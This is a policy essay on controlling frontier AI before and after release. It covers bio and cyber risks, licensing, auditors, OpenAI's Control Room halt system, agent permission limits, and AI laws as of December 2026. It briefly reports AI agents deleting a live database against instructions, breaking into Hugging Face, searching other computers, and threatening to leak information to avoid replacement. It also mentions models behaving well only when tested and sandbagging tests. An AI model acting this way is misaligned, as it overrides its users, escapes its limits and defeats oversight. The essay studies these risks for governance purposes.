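A cyberattack can do most of its damage before anyone responds, and victims can rarely sue the attackers. Tests can measure a model's hacking ability, but blocking the model completely would also deny it to defenders, so giving defenders early access is the better control. It is unclear how long the early access period should last, because few cases show how quickly attackers and defenders progress when both have the latest models.

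The case for controls before release is strongest for biological misuse, because a developer could not pay for the damage of a pandemic or stop one with a software update. The evidence that current models would help someone make a biological weapon is still inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. This was a reasonable response to the uncertainty, but it doesn't work for models with open weights, since users can remove the safeguards.

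Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's or user's wishes and people can't reliably stop it. The known cases have been limited so far. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that in July 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database after the user asked it to pause changes. Controls introduced at release often come too late for this risk. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, before OpenAI offered the model to customers.

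Tests are also least reliable here because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. The evidence of catastrophic danger comes mainly from experiments and expert opinion, and some of the experiments were contrived. In fictional company settings, for example, some models threatened to reveal sensitive information to avoid being replaced.

Expert opinion doesn't settle how large these dangers are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks over the next five years. On average, the experts gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody took further precautions. Even with practical precautions, they gave each of the 24 risks a more than 5% chance of causing one.

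Those estimates look too high to take literally. If the 24 risks were independent and each had a 5% chance, there would be a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. The risks overlap, so the combined chance would be lower, but the definition of catastrophe was also broad, covering a loss of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths. The survey is more useful for ranking risks than for setting *p* in the formula, and it put weapons and cyberattacks among the five most severe.

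### How an international report sorts the same risks

In November 2026, the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, published a report that sorts risks by urgency (current harm, speed of spread and time left to intervene) and consequences (reach, duration and reversibility).

| | Limited, easily corrected consequences | Widespread, hard-to-reverse consequences |
|---|---|---|
| High urgency | Respond quickly | Put safeguards in place before release |
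| Low urgency | Manage routinely | Monitor over the long term |

Both methods support controls before release for biological misuse and for agents that people might lose control of. They differ mainly over harms that are severe for each victim but don't spread across society. A sexual deepfake of one person is urgent and local, so the conference's scheme seems to favour a rapid response. The four-question test favours a control before release because the harm is irreversible and the check is easy.

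The conference's scheme also leaves out whether anyone can pay victims and whether a test works. It would treat two equally fast and local harms the same way, even if an insurer would compensate victims of one and nobody would compensate victims of the other. But officials can apply it to a new risk before they know much about the law or the available tests. The World Internet Conference sets no numerical thresholds and expects a risk's classification to change as evidence accumulates.

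### Kinds of control before release

A capability test measures what a system can do, such as whether it can break into a company's network. Testers should look for the system's best performance, since a determined criminal will try more than once. The developer should decide in advance what result would lead it to delay release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, set two thresholds. The company would not release a model with "High" capability until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it would also require safeguards during development.

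Safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers and checking who its users are. They can let a developer release a capable model without giving everyone its most dangerous abilities. Testers therefore need to try to get around the safeguards, as well as measure what the model can do without them.

In a staged release, the developer gives a system to a few users first. Suppose a chatbot makes a serious error once in every 100,000 conversations. If 1,000 people each have ten conversations a day for a week, there is about a 50% chance that the error appears. With 10,000 people it is almost certain to appear, with seven errors expected. A developer that went straight to 10 million conversations a day would expect 100 errors every day. Staged release works when someone notices a small number of errors and those errors do limited harm, so it is a bad way to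 find out whether a model can start a pandemic.

Outside auditors check whether a developer's tests and safeguards are as good as the developer claims. To do this, they need access to the model, the test records and the staff. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may be reluctant to criticize it for fear of losing a customer, so the law should set standards for auditors as well as developers.

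Under licensing, a developer needs a government's permission to release a system or even to start building it. That can stop a company that has underestimated the risks of its system, but the quality of the decision then depends on the regulator. Licensing makes the most sense for the few systems that could do enormous harm.

Companies can also give their own staff the power to stop dangerous work. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article by 卜, describes guidelines that OpenAI published in September 2026. Before starting or continuing an important stage of training, a team must write a safety case, which is an argument with evidence that the training is safe. A colleague outside the team then looks for weaknesses in it, and any senior reviewer can veto the training.

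A veto over release is a serious control if reviewers are willing to use it. But they work for a company that loses money when a release is delayed, and a rival's lower standards can add to the pressure to approve it. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that one company's carelessness can weaken other companies' incentives to be careful. A legal minimum standard reduces that problem because it applies to every company.

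### Responding faster after release

A faster response can sometimes replace a check. Monitoring speeds up detection, a rule about when to stop speeds up the decision, and an automatic halt speeds up the action. Rollback, which restores an earlier version of the system, can end the harm from a bad update within minutes if the developer has kept that version and the harm hasn't already spread beyond the system.

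OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can stop their model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitoring system sends Control Room the number of the job to stop. When that job next requests model output, the software running the model checks the job's permission and rejects the request. Stored copies of earlier permissions cause the delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate.

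If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all the requests it covers, so work stops rather than continuing unsupervised. That is a good choice for research, where an interruption mostly wastes time and money. A hospital that relied on an AI service would need a backup before its supplier used the same rule.

A halt that takes 35 seconds is fast enough for most harms but too slow for a few. In that time, the Code-Red worm would have grown by only about 1%, while the Slammer worm, at its initial speed, would have grown seventeenfold. Grok posted sexualised images at about 190 a minute, so it would have posted about 110 more before a similar halt took effect.

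But the 35 seconds begin when a person or a monitoring system triggers the stop. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Cutting the final step from an hour to 35 seconds would barely have changed the total response time, and faster detection would have helped far more.

In July 2026, OpenAI also tested detection by recreating a small set of situations in which a model had taken unwanted actions. New safeguards caught considerably more of these actions. OpenAI judged every missed action to be of low severity, including one in which the model searched other computers without a good reason. OpenAI already knew about these situations, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the safeguards would catch a new kind of misbehaviour.

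The monitoring also requires about 20% more computing power during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. That is a lot for a company whose main expense is computing, but it may be cheaper than delaying a whole model.

Halting a model prevents further output but doesn't stop harm that continues without the model. If an agent has already sent malicious code to another computer, the code keeps running. Stolen data, saved deepfakes and dangerous instructions also remain with whoever has them. OpenAI's halt can't stop another company's model or a copy of open weights on someone's own computer. A halt also doesn't help if the monitoring system never detects the harm.

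Control Room covers OpenAI's research, while the company's public services have separate shutdown arrangements. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that OpenAI also trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, and that jobs stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Training offline protects outsiders even if the automatic stop is slow.

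Limits on an agent's permissions can protect people in the same way. In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) propose that AI agents should never make irreversible decisions, directly control critical resources or expand their own powers without outside approval. They point out that rare failures add up as agents act more often. If one action in a million caused an irreversible loss, and agents took a million actions a day, the chance of at least one such loss each day would be 63%.

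Shu and Wei present their main result as a theorem, but they come close to assuming its conclusion, since an agent that never has dangerous powers can't misuse them. Real agents may also find powers that nobody meant to give them. Still, the proposal is practical for many ordinary tasks. An agent could prepare a large payment or a change to a live database for a person to approve. If people approve hundreds of such requests a day, though, they may stop reading them, so companies should require approval only for actions that nobody can reverse.

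### What the law requires in December 2026

Most current laws require developers to publish information or report incidents. Few give anyone the power to block a release.

| Law or policy | What developers must do | Do they need approval before release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models with systemic risk, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents | No |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | No |
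| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, in force from the start of 2027 | Meet similar duties, and undergo annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Nothing compulsory, but the government seeks access up to 30 days before release | Not officially |

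Under its AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing such a model, but the European Commission can make them restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Separate rules for high-risk uses, including hiring, will require an assessment before sale. The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

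California's law concerns catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Developers must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that New York's law applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue, so bad publicity may deter them more than the fine.

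The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in 2025, would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law relies on publication and reporting instead. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois law the first state law with this requirement.

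Duties to publish can still influence a release. If a company ignores its own published framework, investors, journalists and future plaintiffs can use that against it. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a failure to follow safety rules or industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. But a company can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it, and even an honest report won't stop a dangerous release unless someone acts on it.

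The laws also focus mainly on models that companies release, but a company can lose control of a model while using it internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under California and EU law, includes some internal uses where a model might get around human oversight. This extension is sensible because an agent with access to a company's computers can do damage before any customer uses it.

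The US government has more influence over releases than its executive order suggests. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to a licensing system, although the order disclaims one. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

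### Objections to approval before release

Critics of testing before release point out that many harms appear only in use. Paz (2025) argues in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* that harm comes from how a model, its users and its setting interact, so regulators can't predict it from the model alone. His main evidence comes from university drop-out rates, a distant comparison, but the hiring example supports the same point.

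Even a good test can miss rare failures. If a model makes no serious error in 3,000 test conversations, testers can be about 95% confident that its serious error rate is below one in 1,000 conversations. At 10 million conversations a day, there could still be up to 10,000 serious errors daily. Testing before release is therefore better at finding dangerous abilities, which testers can deliberately provoke, than at finding rare mistakes. Ordinary chatbots need monitoring after release whatever their test results.

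Requiring approval can also protect large companies from competition. A $5 million application would cost a start-up with $20 million in revenue a quarter of that revenue, but would cost a company with $50 billion in revenue only 0.01%. Large companies can also hire former officials and influence the rules.

Exempting small companies, as the New York law does, reduces their burden, but a start-up with little revenue could still publish a model with dangerous biological abilities, and it would be the least able to pay for the harm. Regulators should therefore base the strictest requirements on what a model can do, and pay for small developers' tests if necessary. Paz warns that companies restructure their products to stay below regulatory thresholds. A capability threshold is harder to avoid than one based on revenue, although a developer might make its model perform badly on the test.

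The risk of political control is a more serious objection. A government that can block a model can demand that the model stop criticising the government. It can also favour a company whose managers support the ruling party. This is a danger in a system whose rules the public can't read, whether or not it happened in June 2026.

The strict conditions that American courts set for film licensing offer a partial answer. A licensing law for AI could similarly limit officials to a published list of dangers, require them to give written reasons, and allow a model's release if they miss a deadline. A judge could review evidence about weapons in private. These safeguards would slow decisions but make the licensing power harder to abuse.

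Delay has a cost even if officials act fairly. Suppose a new model would bring $10 billion a year more in benefits than the one it replaces. A 30-day wait would cost about $820 million in lost benefits. If 1% of such models were dangerous and the review caught half of them, the wait would be worthwhile only if each dangerous release would otherwise cause losses above about $164 billion, and few AI risks are that large. If officials tested the model while the developer completed its own checks, the extra delay and its cost could be close to zero.

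Together, these objections are strong reasons not to require approval for every AI system. They are weaker against a requirement limited to models that might help start a pandemic or carry out large cyberattacks by themselves. Few companies build such models, and the possible losses are large enough to justify some delay.

### Resilience as an alternative

Resilience is a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect that AI will be transformative and that highly capable models will remain widely available. If so, restricting access to a few of those models can't be the main protection. People also need defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as secure software and screening DNA orders for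 dangerous sequences.

They also argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. A new drug still has to go through clinical trials, even if AI discovers it in a day. This gives institutions some time to adapt, and the researchers want to use that time to reform them. They write that slowing change can "buy valuable time", but that protecting the status quo for its own sake can block useful technology, such as self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

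Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that drastic measures based on the fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an important but ordinary technology. Concentrating AI in a few companies, for instance, could increase inequality and leave everyone dependent on the same systems.

One reply is that the bottlenecks slowing useful applications of AI don't always slow harmful ones. A hospital has to train staff and satisfy regulators before it adopts AI, but a criminal doesn't, and needs only one successful attack. Some harmful projects face practical obstacles, especially in biology. Software attacks face fewer, so institutions may have much less time to adapt to them.

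Resilience also takes time to build. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries' preparations for frontier AI risks, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. This supports the claim that governments have neglected resilience, but it also means they can't yet rely on it. A control on a dangerous new model can give them time to build it.

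Deciding how early to act is still difficult. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed. Waiting is often sensible when people can reverse the harm. But in a pandemic, conclusive evidence might come only after millions of people have caught the disease.

The choice between resilience and prior controls therefore depends partly on timing. Suppose a government needs two years to build a DNA-screening system, and a model that makes biological attacks much easier is ready today. A temporary limit on the model would protect people while the government built the system. If the government used those two years only to renew the limit, a rival might release a similar model anyway, and people would be no better protected than before.
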